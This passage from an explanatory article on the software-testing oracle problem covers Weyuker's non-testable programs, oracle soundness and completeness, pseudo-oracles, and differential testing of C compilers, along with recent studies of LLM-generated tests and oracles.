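# The test-oracle problem and pseudo-oracles in software testing

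## What is a test oracle?

A test oracle is the procedure or person that decides whether a program behaves correctly when run on a chosen test input. Many programs have no oracle, because nobody knows the right answer or because working it out would take too much work. Testers call this the oracle problem. Since the 1970s they have developed various substitutes, including second programs written to the same specification, checks on part of the output, crash detectors and human judges.

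Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain test oracles with a function called isLeapYear. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Suppose a tester runs the function on 1900 and it returns false. To judge that output "correct" or "incorrect", the tester needs to know from a source other than the test run that 1900 was not a leap year. The tester can check this against the calendar rule in seconds, but there is no such rule to look up for a program that simulates the collision of two galaxies.

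The term goes back to the computer scientist William Howden's 1978 paper, *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. Howden "believes that he was the person who coined the term", according to Bolton (2005), in *DevelopSense Newsletter Volume 2, Number 2*, and Howden wrote in 2008 that the 1978 paper appears to have introduced it. The paper dealt with two other questions: when testing can prove a program correct, and how often different testing strategies reveal errors. Answering either one depends on somebody being able to recognise an error.

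In a 1981 survey, later quoted by the testing consultant Michael Bolton on his site DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing requires some external mechanism for checking output. This could be a table, hand-calculated values, simulated results or an informal description of the requirements. Elaine Weyuker, who disputed this presupposition in her 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs, called it the oracle assumption, the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether a test's output is correct.

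Early testing theory also relied on this assumption. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) criticized an influential framework in which every testing system had a single built-in oracle. The framework required only that a correct program pass every test, so even an oracle that passed every program on every test would qualify.

### The definition

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, gave the definition that most later work cites. They start from test activities, which are either stimuli or responses. A stimulus is anything that can change the program's observable behaviour, so it includes the input but also configuration settings or the contents of a database. A response is anything a tester can observe, which includes the output but also the running time or the memory used. A practical test has at least one stimulus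 and, after it, at least one observation. A test oracle $D$ is then a partial function from sequences of test activities to true (accept) or false (reject):

$$D : T_A \rightharpoonup \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

A test oracle can also be probabilistic, returning a number between 0 and 1, when a definite verdict would require too many resources or some imprecision is tolerable.

The word "partial" needs care here. A partial function has no value for some arguments, so an oracle in this sense may simply give no verdict on some tests. A printed table of the leap years from 1900 to 2000 is an example: it settles every year in its range and leaves 2104 open. Weyuker's "partial oracle" is a different thing, a check that recognises some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. Take the rule that any year reported as a leap year must divide by 4. It rejects an answer of true for 2023, but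 it has no objection to true for 1900, which is also wrong. (Barr and colleagues add to the muddle by using "partial test oracle" for an oracle that can answer questions for some inputs.)

Howden's 2008 paper handles this more neatly by adding a third verdict, "Unknown". A check like the divide-by-4 rule returns either Invalid or Unknown, never Valid. Ordinary test software has only pass and fail, and it records Unknown as a pass. So when the check returns Unknown for a wrong answer about 1900, the software records a pass.

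### Soundness and completeness

To say how good an oracle is, Barr and colleagues compare it with the ground truth $G$, an imaginary oracle that gives the right verdict on every test. Outside trivial cases nobody has $G$. It is there to make two definitions possible, for any test activity sequence $a$:

- $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, so that everything $D$ accepts is correct.
- $D$ is complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, so that $D$ accepts everything correct.

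An oracle is unsound if it accepts some wrong outputs (missed faults) and incomplete if it can reject correct ones (false alarms).

For a program that should return the square of a number, a lenient oracle accepts any output that is zero or more, because squares are never negative. A strict oracle accepts only outputs that equal the input squared and are also larger than the input, because its author assumed that squaring makes a number bigger.

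| Input | Output | Ground truth | Lenient oracle | Strict oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | correct | accepts | accepts |
| 3 | −9 | wrong | rejects | rejects |
| 3 | 10 | wrong | accepts (missed fault) | rejects |
| 1 | 1 | correct | accepts | rejects (false alarm) |

The lenient oracle is complete but unsound, while the strict one is sound but incomplete. The strict oracle would also reject 0.25 as the square of 0.5. An oracle that checked only that the output exceeds the input would be neither sound nor complete, because it would accept 10 as the square of 3 and reject 1 as the square of 1.

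Neither property is enough on its own, since an oracle that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Staats and colleagues, who had published much the same definitions four years earlier, call an oracle perfect when it has both. They think testers mostly aim for completeness and usually fall short by making the oracle too precise. For example, an oracle might expect 1⅓ and reject 1.3334, even though 1.3334 is precise enough for the application. They consider soundness rare in practice, because an oracle typically checks only some of a program's outputs and misses any fault that shows up only in the others.

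People who build bug-finding tools often use "sound" the other way round. In *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder*, Correnson and Steinhöfel (2023) call a bug finder sound for testing if every bug it reports is real. A tool that never reports anything meets this standard trivially. They contrast this kind of soundness with that of a verifier, a tool that tries to prove that a program has some property. If a sound verifier declares a program safe, the program is safe. For a test oracle, the bug finder's soundness means that every rejected output is wrong, or $\neg D(a) \Rightarrow \neg G(a)$, which is the contrapositive of $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. So, wherever the oracle gives a verdict, the bug finder's soundness is what Barr and colleagues call completeness.

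Smaragdakis (2016) traced the same ambiguity to the divide between dynamic analysis, which runs the program, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Smaragdakis wrote in the slides that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". NIST, the US standards institute, avoids the clash in its criteria for analysis tools by calling a tool sound when all its findings are correct, whether they report that a weakness is present or absent. A sound oracle, like a sound verifier, accepts only correct behaviour.

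### Where the verdict comes from

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups.

Specified oracles (317 publications) check the program against a formal description of what it should do. In DAISTS, an early example, the tester writes equations about a data structure. One such equation is that pushing an item onto a stack that is not full and then popping it off gives back the original stack. The tool runs both sides and compares the results. If they differ, either the program or the equation is wrong. However, most programs have no formal specification, and where one exists, it may be too abstract to compare directly with concrete output.

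Derived oracles (245 publications) take their information from other existing sources: an earlier version of the program, its documentation, records of past runs, or a separately written program for the same job, which testers call a pseudo-oracle. Implicit oracles (76) need no specification because they detect behavior, such as crashing, that is wrong in nearly any program. The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automated oracle is available and a person has to judge the results. Researchers try to reduce that person's work, for instance by cutting the number of tests or making the generated inputs more realistic.

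These counts measure what researchers have written about. They are a poor guide to what testers do, since the same survey reports that most testers in industry had neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles and had to check results by hand.

Language models have since added a source of verdicts that fits none of the four groups. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which these models write oracles or act as oracles, and had to add a category for verdicts that rest only on what the model learned in training. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reaches a verdict without a specification. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking of any oracle what one would point to in defending its verdict. A tester can point to the relevant line of a specification, but not to anything comparable in a model's weights.

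### Why more inputs do not help

Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but volume does not make up for a weak check, because every new input produces another output that needs a verdict. If a person takes a minute to check each output, 100,000 generated tests take about 1,700 hours. Barr and colleagues observe that nearly four decades of research on input generation had produced many advances, but none addressed whether the resulting outputs were right.

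The usual workaround is a regression oracle, in which the tool runs the program, records the output, and expects the same output next time. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) say in *Nexus* that most work on automated test generation relies on this method. It catches later changes, but it can't reveal a fault already in the program $P$. The expected value for input $i$ is $P(i)$, so the test compares $P(i)$ with itself and passes however many inputs the tool tries.

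It can be hard to notice that a test takes its expected result from the code it is testing. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator with a test for holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that aircraft fly over a fixed point while they wait. A seeded fault (an error inserted on purpose) lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank its turning radius by 24%. The test allowed the width of the loop to deviate by only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turning-radius function at the same wrong speed. When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedure instead, the test suite caught 8 more of the 46 seeded faults in that part of the program. This evidence comes from one author and one system, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other software,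 but the error would cancel out in any test that computes the expected and actual results from the same wrong value.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the same effect in tests written by a language model. They seeded faults into 145 past code changes from three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. The model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of those tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the corrected version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still did so. Following current practice, the researchers had the model revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, so the figures reflect that procedure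 more than a model's ability to notice the fault.

Writing tests from a description of the program avoids copying its faults, but a person or tool must still work out the correct output. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write complete tests from plain-language descriptions, and traced the cause of each incorrect test by hand. On six of their seven benchmarks, about 80% to 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but I don't expect the split to reverse, because inventing an input is much easier than computing the correct output for it. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, hid the code from the model and found that the resulting oracles agreed better with the written requirements than with the program. They still call the oracle problem "a major bottleneck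 in automated testing".

The number of faults a set of tests finds depends on the oracle as well as the tests, so Staats and colleagues argue that researchers must use the same oracle for both when they compare two ways of choosing tests, or the comparison isn't fair. They complain that influential studies had not reported which oracle they used.

### Oracles as heuristics

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls the authoritative oracle, a tool that reliably tells you whether the program passed, "a myth". Testers instead have heuristics, which are decision rules that are useful but not always correct. Any of them can produce a false alarm or a miss, in which the program did something wrong but the tester believes it passed.

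Kaner credits the argument to Doug Hoffman, who presented it at a conference in 1998. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 matches the expected output, but if it takes ten hours, something is clearly broken. Conversely, a test that expects a network printer to print a page within a minute can fail because another computer has just sent the printer a long document, even though the printer is working correctly. Hoffman explains that nobody can fully specify the state of a system before or after a test. The program may have leaked memory, deleted a file or sent an email, and the expected result covers none of these. A tester cannot check for them all either, because each diagnostic changes the state of the machine.

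On DevelopSense, Bolton defines an oracle as a means of recognising a problem during testing, and holds that a pass proves nothing. His definition leaves out correctness. A calculator that displays the right answer in white on a white background is correct but useless. A desktop clock that drifts by fractions of a second and resets itself every minute is almost never exactly right, but its owner does not care.

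I think this contradicts the formal definitions less than it seems to. If behaviour means only the returned value, an oracle for 2 + 2 can always be right, and so can one for isLeapYear. The ten-hour addition is a counterexample only if running time counts as behaviour, which the definition of a response in Barr and colleagues' survey allows. Kaner's claim is most convincing for whole running systems, where the list of possible failures is endless. The survey largely agrees about such systems, since it holds that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. It mentions a philosophical way to avoid this limit, which is to define correctness as whatever a human judge accepts, so that the judge is always right. But Bolton's examples of mistaken oracles include a usually reliable expert who has forgotten something.

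## Which programs did Weyuker call non-testable?

Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called a program non-testable if it meets either of two conditions:

1. No oracle exists for it.
2. Working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

Weyuker, then at New York University, considered these programs common. In an earlier, 1980 version of the paper, which Kaner quotes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, she wrote that testers can seldom obtain a practical oracle, and that one seldom even exists.

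### The three classes

Weyuker sorted non-testable programs into three classes. One consists of programs that people write to find an answer they don't have. She and Martin Davis remarked in 1981 that nobody would have to write such a program if they already had the right answer (quoted in Zhang, Harman and colleagues' 2019 survey, *Machine Learning Testing*). The simulation of colliding galaxies belongs to this class. So does a program that forecasts next week's weather, although its forecast can be checked once the week has passed.

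Another class consists of programs that produce too much output to check in full. Each line may be easy to verify, but there are so many that the tester checks a few and glances over the rest.

The remaining class consists of programs whose tester misunderstands the specification. Suppose the person testing isLeapYear believes that every fourth year is a leap year, without exception. The tester then compares the program with their own mistaken specification instead of the real one.

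This last class doesn't fit well with the others. Someone who tests a galaxy simulation knows that they have no oracle and can look for a substitute, but the mistaken tester of isLeapYear believes they already have one and so has no reason to look. Strictly speaking, isLeapYear doesn't meet either of Weyuker's conditions, because an oracle exists and is easy to use, and a colleague may well have it.

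Weyuker also described a case in which a tester can't even judge whether an output is plausible. A partial oracle, such as the rule that leap years are divisible by 4, catches some wrong answers. But if a program reports that the thousandth digit of pi is 4, the tester has no reason to suspect it, because nobody has an intuition about which digit should be there. The tester also can't accept an answer for being close, because a digit is either right or wrong.

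### Testing on simpler data

One remedy is to write a second program to the same specification, which Howden later reported that Weyuker had suggested as the best course. Another, which takes less work and which testers routinely use, is to run the program on simple data for which they know the correct results.

Weyuker's example is a program that generates every possible ordering of ten baseball teams. There are 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, so checking one per second without a break would take six weeks, and the tester would also have to make sure that none was missing or repeated. The solution is to make the number of teams a parameter and test the program with four. A tester can write out the 4! = 24 orderings by hand and compare them with the output. If they match, the tester infers that the program will also work for ten teams.

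All testing short of trying every input involves an inference like this. Testers normally leave out inputs they expect to learn little from, but here, as Weyuker pointed out, they leave out inputs they may consider important, simply because they can't check the results.

Those are often the inputs on which programs fail. Weyuker mentioned errors from rounding, truncation and overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space the program reserves for it. Suppose the baseball program counts its orderings with a signed 16-bit integer, which can go up to 32,767. It works for four teams and even for seven, which have 5,040 orderings, but eight teams have 40,320 and the counter overflows. Another version might store each team's number as a single digit, which would work until the tenth team.

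*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) gives a recent example. An AI coding agent wrote a small operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. It tested these tools on 16 small programs with known results. The assembler miscalculated the upper half of 64-bit numbers, but none of the small programs used the instruction that produces them. The operating system did, and the fault became apparent only when the agent tried to start it and the machine never got past the first 512 bytes of code.

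Later researchers made the method more systematic with bounded exhaustive testing, which runs a limited version of a program on every possible input. Testers are then less likely to miss a fault because they didn't try the right small input, but they still have to determine whether each output is correct. Howden noted that even the limited version usually has so many inputs that an automatic tool must judge the outputs, and for many programs there is no simple way to build one.

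### What a wrong verdict costs

A tester without a reliable oracle can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. For example, a tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might test a version of isLeapYear that makes the same mistake. If they run it on all 800 years from 1601 to 2400, they will accept every answer, even though the answers for 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300 are wrong.

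Weyuker held that even exhaustive testing guarantees nothing without a reliable oracle. Normally, only exhaustive testing can prove a program correct, because it leaves no input untried. But it shows only that the oracle accepts the program's behaviour on every input, or $D(a)$ for every $a$. Concluding that the behaviour is correct, or $G(a)$, requires the oracle to be sound.

Given a correct version of isLeapYear, the same tester rejects six correct outputs and wastes time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Worse, they may "repair" the program and introduce the fault they missed in the other version.

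Something similar happened to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In 2006 Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, warned that two lines in the library's random number generator used memory to which the program had not yet assigned a value. The warning was correct, but it didn't mean the code was faulty. The two lines looked almost the same but did very different things, according to the Linux news site LWN. One mixed fresh randomness into the pool from which the generator draws. As Cox (2008) recounts in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian knew that he didn't understand the code, asked about it on an OpenSSL mailing list, and then disabled both lines. For well over a year, Debian systems generated encryption keys from so few starting points that an attacker could try them all.

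Monperrus found both kinds of wrong verdict in the tests for the AI-written operating system. Of the 127 recorded defects, 12 were in the oracles and the scripts around them. Some checking commands printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had already failed, which misled the agent about what was wrong. Another script gave up waiting for a startup message from a working machine, because the emulator had discarded everything the machine printed before the script connected, including that message. These figures come from a single session and include only defects the agent noticed. An oracle that wrongly accepts everything is easy to overlook, so the true number may be higher.

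### What testers should write down

If testers can't always get an oracle, they can at least be open about what they used in its place. Weyuker proposed five items as the minimum documentation for a test:

- the criteria for selecting the test data, such as reaching every branch of the program, or just picking cases with known answers
- how fully the tests met those criteria (all of the branches, or 30% of them?)
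- the test data
- the output for each item of test data
- how the tester decided that the output was correct or acceptable.

None of this makes a program more testable, but it helps people decide whether to rely on it, because "matched a published table" and "looked about right" both appear as a pass in a summary of results. The last item is the easiest to leave out, and the studies that Staats and colleagues criticized did so.

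### Which systems count now

Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably for situations where applying an oracle is infeasible. They looked for papers from before mid-2014 that offered an automated way to find faults in such systems. They found 141 and dropped four for low quality. The methods in the other 137 fall into five families: comparing separate implementations, checking relations between several runs, placing assertions in the code, training a machine-learning model to act as the oracle, and applying statistical tests to many outputs.

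Patel and Hierons's scope is narrower than Weyuker's in two ways. They included a paper only if it addressed the lack of a mechanism for judging outputs. This excludes cases where the tester misunderstands the specification, since that tester has a mechanism and trusts it. They also excluded methods that test a program against a specification or model, reasoning that the oracle problem implies that neither is available. That doesn't follow from Weyuker's definition, since the baseball program has a one-sentence specification but the tester doesn't have the six weeks needed to check its output.

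In another respect, the term has grown to include non-deterministic programs, which can give different outputs for the same input. These have no obvious place in Weyuker's classes, though the classes do have room for the machine-learning and other knowledge-discovery programs that the mapping study covers, and for those that do complex processing, handle large amounts of data or produce images. A program that shuffles a pack of cards, for example, has no single correct output that anyone could supply to the tester, even in principle. Five of the study's six general search strings targeted random, probabilistic or otherwise non-deterministic programs, so its sample probably contains more of them than a neutral search would have found.

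Other authors have extended the list. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) names compilers, simulators and search engines as programs that may have no oracle, or none that is feasible to use. According to *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), scientific programs often lack a perfect oracle, yet many techniques for selecting tests assume one exists. Zhang and colleagues report that people sometimes regard machine-learning systems in general as non-testable.

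Software built on language models has several of these difficulties at once. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) notes that such software can give many valid responses to one input and behaves differently when the wording changes slightly. Testers may therefore need millions of inputs, and the people hired to label the outputs may disagree on what is correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, as often "distributional rather than point-valued". Whether an answer is acceptable can also depend on who asked, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question.

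### A property of the program or of the tester?

Weyuker's own examples suggest that whether a program is non-testable depends partly on what the tester knows. One example is the thousandth digit of pi, which had been available for decades when Weyuker used it. The early computer ENIAC calculated pi to 2,037 decimal places in 1949, as Yoo notes in the lecture slides *Non-testable Programs and Metamorphic Testing*. Counting from the decimal point, the thousandth digit is 9, and anyone who knows this has an oracle for that one output. Weyuker's remark about intuition still holds, because a tester without the calculated digits could not have guessed it.

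A table can also be wrong. Yoo also gives the example of William Shanks, who spent 15 years calculating pi to 707 places. His result, which the slides date to 1874, was correct only up to the 527th place, and nobody found the error until 1946. Before then, a tester who used it to check the 600th digit would have had no reason to doubt the oracle, just like the tester who misunderstands leap years.

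Whether a program is testable can depend on the tester's money as much as on their knowledge. Yoo gives image classification as an example of a program with too much output to verify. But a person can label an ordinary photograph in a second or two, so a classifier is easy to test on a hundred photographs. On ten million, it is non-testable for a student but perhaps not for a large company. Weyuker's second condition allows for this difference, since "too difficult in practice" has to mean too difficult for a particular tester.

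Programmers can make some programs easier to test. Adding a parameter to the baseball program, for example, made it possible to test it on four teams. In *Testability of Software Components*, Freedman (1991) argued that one can assess testability from a specification, before anyone writes the program. Freedman calls a program testable if its outputs depend only on its stated inputs and if a tester can produce any output the specification allows by choosing a suitable input. In an experiment, people took less time to build and test a program written from such a specification. These properties make tests easier to repeat and interpret, but they don't provide the correct output. A galaxy simulation could have both properties, and a tester could still have no idea whether the stars ended up in the right places.

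The label "non-testable" makes most sense when applied to a program together with the inputs of interest and the tester's knowledge and budget. The baseball program, for example, is testable with four teams but not with ten. The tester's circumstances matter less for non-deterministic programs. No single shuffle is correct, so a larger budget can't help find one, but someone still has to know what range of outputs is acceptable.

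A program can have a useful check and still be non-testable in Weyuker's sense. Terragni proposes testing language models by changing an input systematically and checking whether the output changes as expected, and describes this as a move from "untestable" to "testable". The method can expose faults without anyone labelling outputs. But the tester still doesn't know whether any particular output is correct, so the software is still non-testable by Weyuker's definition.

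## Can a second program stand in for the oracle?

Testing on simple data leaves the difficult inputs untried. A second program can cover them, because it accepts the same inputs as the first. Davis and Weyuker called such a program a pseudo-oracle in their 1981 paper, *Pseudo-Oracles for Non-Testable Programs*. The method has four steps:

1. A programmer writes another program to the same specification, preferably without having seen the first.
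2. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs.
3. The tester compares the outputs.
4. If they agree, the tester accepts the result. If they differ, the tester investigates.

The baseball program counts its orderings with a 16-bit integer. For ten teams, the counter overflows several times and ends at 24,320, which looks plausible. A second version in Python, whose integers can grow to any size, reports 3,628,800. Because the results differ, the tester can see that something is wrong without having known either number beforehand.

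Davis and Weyuker wanted the second program to be quick to write, in a very high-level language where one line can replace many. It can be slow and use a lot of memory, since only testers run it, so the programmer can choose the most obvious method. In Python, for example, one library call lists all the orderings of ten teams. In an even smaller example from the newsletter Computer Things, a programmer who has written a fast multiplication routine can check it against ordinary multiplication on random pairs of numbers.

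Comparing long outputs by eye is the kind of work the tester was trying to avoid, so a third program has to compare them. Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that the tester then needs three programs to get the results of one. The third program isn't always trivial. For example, two correct baseball programs may list the same orderings in a different sequence, so the third program has to sort both lists first.

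Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a pseudo-oracle used at Amazon. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Customers use a version written in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The team tests it against a simpler model written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 11,579 in the corresponding Rust components. Its median time to decide a request is 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust version. The team runs each kind of test for six hours a day, usually on millions of random inputs, and comparing the two versions has exposed ten bugs.

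### What the tester sees

There are five possible combinations of right and wrong outputs, but the tester sees only agreement or disagreement. In this table, both programs count the orderings of ten teams:

| Program under test | Pseudo-oracle | Tester sees | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 | agreement | both are right |
| 24,320 | 3,628,800 | disagreement | the program under test is wrong |
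| 3,628,800 | 24,320 | disagreement | the pseudo-oracle is wrong |
| 24,320 | 362,880 | disagreement | both are wrong, in different ways |
| 24,320 | 24,320 | agreement | both are wrong in the same way (missed fault) |

When the two programs disagree, the tester has to find out which is at fault. If nobody can check the final outputs, the tester can compare intermediate results and look for the first step where the programs diverge, which may be small enough to check by hand. The program under test is often not to blame. Disselkoen and colleagues clearly blame the Rust code for two of their ten bugs and the Lean model for one. They describe the other seven only as differences, such as the two programs using different names for the same function.

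Two wrong programs are more likely to agree when there are few possible outputs. isLeapYear can return only true or false, so if two versions are both wrong about 1900, they must give the same answer. Two programs that count orderings incorrectly are less likely to agree, because each could return any of millions of wrong numbers.

In work reported in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), Susan Brilliant and John Knight pointed out that this kind of testing changes which faults remain. Testers find and repair the faults that cause disagreements, but not those that make every version fail identically. After exhaustive testing, the versions would never disagree, but they could still all produce the same wrong output. Brilliant and Knight therefore rejected an earlier analysis which assumed that identical failures would always be rarer than disagreements. That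 assumption is reasonable when testing starts, but becomes less so as testers repair the faults that cause disagreements.

The method can still find faults that other checks miss. Brilliant and Knight cite a reactor protection system whose developers, Gmeiner and Voges, compared two versions after finishing all their other checks. The comparison revealed another 18 errors, about 14% of all those they found. The developers of the flap and slat software for the Airbus A310 relied on the method more heavily and skipped testing the individual modules, because they believed each version gave the other its most stringent test. This was risky, because the comparison would miss any mistake common to both versions.

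A pseudo-oracle also can't help with inputs that nobody tries. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their random testing missed, all because the tests had not produced the necessary input or had not called the faulty function. None came from the same mistake appearing in both the model and the Rust code. But this is weak evidence that shared mistakes never occur, since they would be the hardest kind to discover.

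### Disagreements between correct programs

Two programs can disagree even if neither has a fault. One cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The usual remedy is to accept outputs that differ by less than some tolerance. A tolerance that is too narrow causes false alarms, and one that is too wide hides faults.

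A tolerance doesn't help when a program makes a decision based on a rounded number. Suppose a program opens a valve when the pressure reaches 100. One version calculates 99.99999 and keeps the valve closed, while another calculates 100.00001 and opens it. The versions take opposite actions even though their calculated pressures are almost identical. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that nobody can guarantee consistent results from versions that make such comparisons.

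Two programs can also disagree because the specification is ambiguous. An early, unreleased version of Cedar could report the length of a piece of text, but the Lean model and the Rust code measured length in different units. Text can be measured in bytes, in the numbered characters of the Unicode standard, or in the symbols a reader sees, and an accented letter can count as one or several depending on the unit. Neither program had miscounted, but the disagreement was worth investigating because it led Disselkoen and colleagues to remove the feature, which they decided would confuse users.

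A specification may also deliberately allow several outputs. For example, a route planner can return either of two equally short routes. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, encountered this problem with compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, and it requires error messages for certain mistakes without prescribing their wording. A comparison program can ignore the permitted differences, but somebody has to identify them and write them into the program.

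### Detecting an error and outvoting it

With two versions, a disagreement reveals an error but not which version made it. With three or more, the tester can take a vote. Barr and colleagues express the two-version case as a test oracle that accepts sequences of the form

$$f_1(x)\,o_1\,f_2(x)\,o_2 : [\,f_1 \neq f_2 \wedge o_1 = o_2\,]$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independently produced versions, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ are their outputs for the same input $x$. The oracle accepts the test if the outputs are equal. For $k$ versions, let $m(o)$ be the number of versions that return output $o$. The oracle accepts if the most common output reaches a threshold $t$:

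$$\max_i m(o_i) \geq t$$

Setting $t = k$ requires all the versions to agree, which for $k = 2$ is the pseudo-oracle. For a majority vote, Barr and colleagues set $t = \lceil k/2 \rceil$. This works for odd $k$, requiring two votes out of three, for example. For even $k$ it requires only half the votes, so four versions split two against two would pass. With two versions the threshold is 1, and the oracle accepts any pair of outputs. The threshold $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + 1$ gives a majority for every $k$.

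The voting formula can also accept a test that the program under test has failed. If two other versions report 3,628,800 orderings and the program under test reports 24,320, two of the three outputs agree, which meets the threshold. A tester who wants to judge one particular program must also check that its output matches the majority.

The formula makes more sense for N-version programming, in which a system runs several versions during normal operation and uses the output that wins the vote. The system can then still produce the right answer when one version fails. Brilliant and Knight distinguish this from a system that only detects errors, which needs two versions and switches to a backup if they disagree. To continue normally after a disagreement, a system needs at least three versions and a voter.

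Using several versions of a program to outvote an error is riskier than using them to detect it. If two of three versions make the same mistake, the voter discards the correct output. A tester who sees the same split investigates it and may discover that the minority was right. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind majority voting, that independently developed programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

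Cost has been the other obstacle, since $N$ versions cost roughly $N$ times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that after 1986 interest came mostly from developers of safety-critical systems, but people have started experimenting again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

### The previous version as a pseudo-oracle

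The easiest second program to obtain is the version from before the developers' latest change. Regression oracles use this earlier version, but they miss old faults because the two versions share most of their code.

Barr and colleagues describe how $D_i$, the oracle for version $i$ of a program, should change for the next version. If the developers only repair a fault, the desired behaviour stays the same, so $D_{i+1} = D_i$. If they add a feature, the tester extends the oracle with verdicts $\Delta D$ for the new behaviour, so $D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \Delta D$. If the requirements change, the new verdicts replace the old ones wherever they conflict.

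These rules apply to an oracle based on what the program should do. An oracle that repeats the old version's outputs raises a false alarm when a fault is successfully repaired. For example, if a programmer corrects isLeapYear to return false for 1900, the old version still returns true, and a tester who trusts it will ask the programmer to restore the fault.

McKeeman says checking whether a result has changed is useless unless somebody knows the result was correct. Later in the paper, though, he recommends recording the outputs of new random tests without checking them. If a recorded output is wrong, the compiler is no worse than before. If the output later changes, either the old version or the new one was wrong, and the developers know where to look. Developers may even want to preserve old faults, because when a company replaces a compiler, customers' programs may depend on the old one's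 quirks. McKeeman therefore suggests flagging every difference between the two compilers, including improvements.

### Differential testing of C compilers

C compilers suit this method because many groups have written them to the same published standard, so the tester doesn't need to write a second program. At Digital Equipment Corporation, McKeeman and his colleagues gave randomly generated C programs to several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared what they printed. McKeeman called this differential testing.

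The team put most of its work into the inputs. A compiler rejects random characters almost immediately, which tests very little of it, so the team generated inputs at seven levels of quality, from random characters up to realistic programs that compile, run and print their results. When the outputs differed, the system generated the same program again with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the rules of C. Otherwise, it shortened the program by deleting statements or simplifying expressions, and kept each change only if the problem remained. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, though it could take more than 10,000 compilations.

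The method exposed new bugs every day. Most were in the compilers the team used for comparison, but a significant number were in Digital's own. Developers still disliked it, because a team already behind on customers' complaints doesn't want more bug reports.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a program generator that avoids producing invalid tests. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a program has no defined meaning. It also listed 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. Csmith analyses each program as it writes it and adds safety checks, so that the program has only one correct meaning. The finished program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If one compiler's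 translation prints a different checksum from the others, that compiler is suspected of having a bug.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC translated a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

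The total overstates what comparison contributed, because a compiler crash can be detected without comparing outputs. The paper divides the 23 bugs in LLVM and GCC that appeared even with optimisation switched off into 12 crashes and 11 wrong translations.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They examined failing programs by hand, so they would have noticed if a majority of the compilers had agreed on a wrong output, but not if all of them had, because there would have been no disagreement to investigate. They suggest that the compilers fail differently because most of the bugs are in the stages that rearrange a program for speed, where each compiler represents the program in its own way. The checksum probably helps too, because it has so many possible values that two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same one.

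Csmith found far fewer bugs in CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. The wrong translations it found came from parts the proof did not cover, or from a limit missing from the formal description of the target machine. As of early 2011, Csmith had found no wrong translations in the development version after about six years of processor time.

The test programs can come from existing code instead of a generator. *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison* (2022) describes testing a compiler for Palm handheld computers this way, without working out the correct output for each test. The tests revealed several hundred bugs, mostly in the company's own code, as well as 18 in GCC.

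### Nine seismic packages

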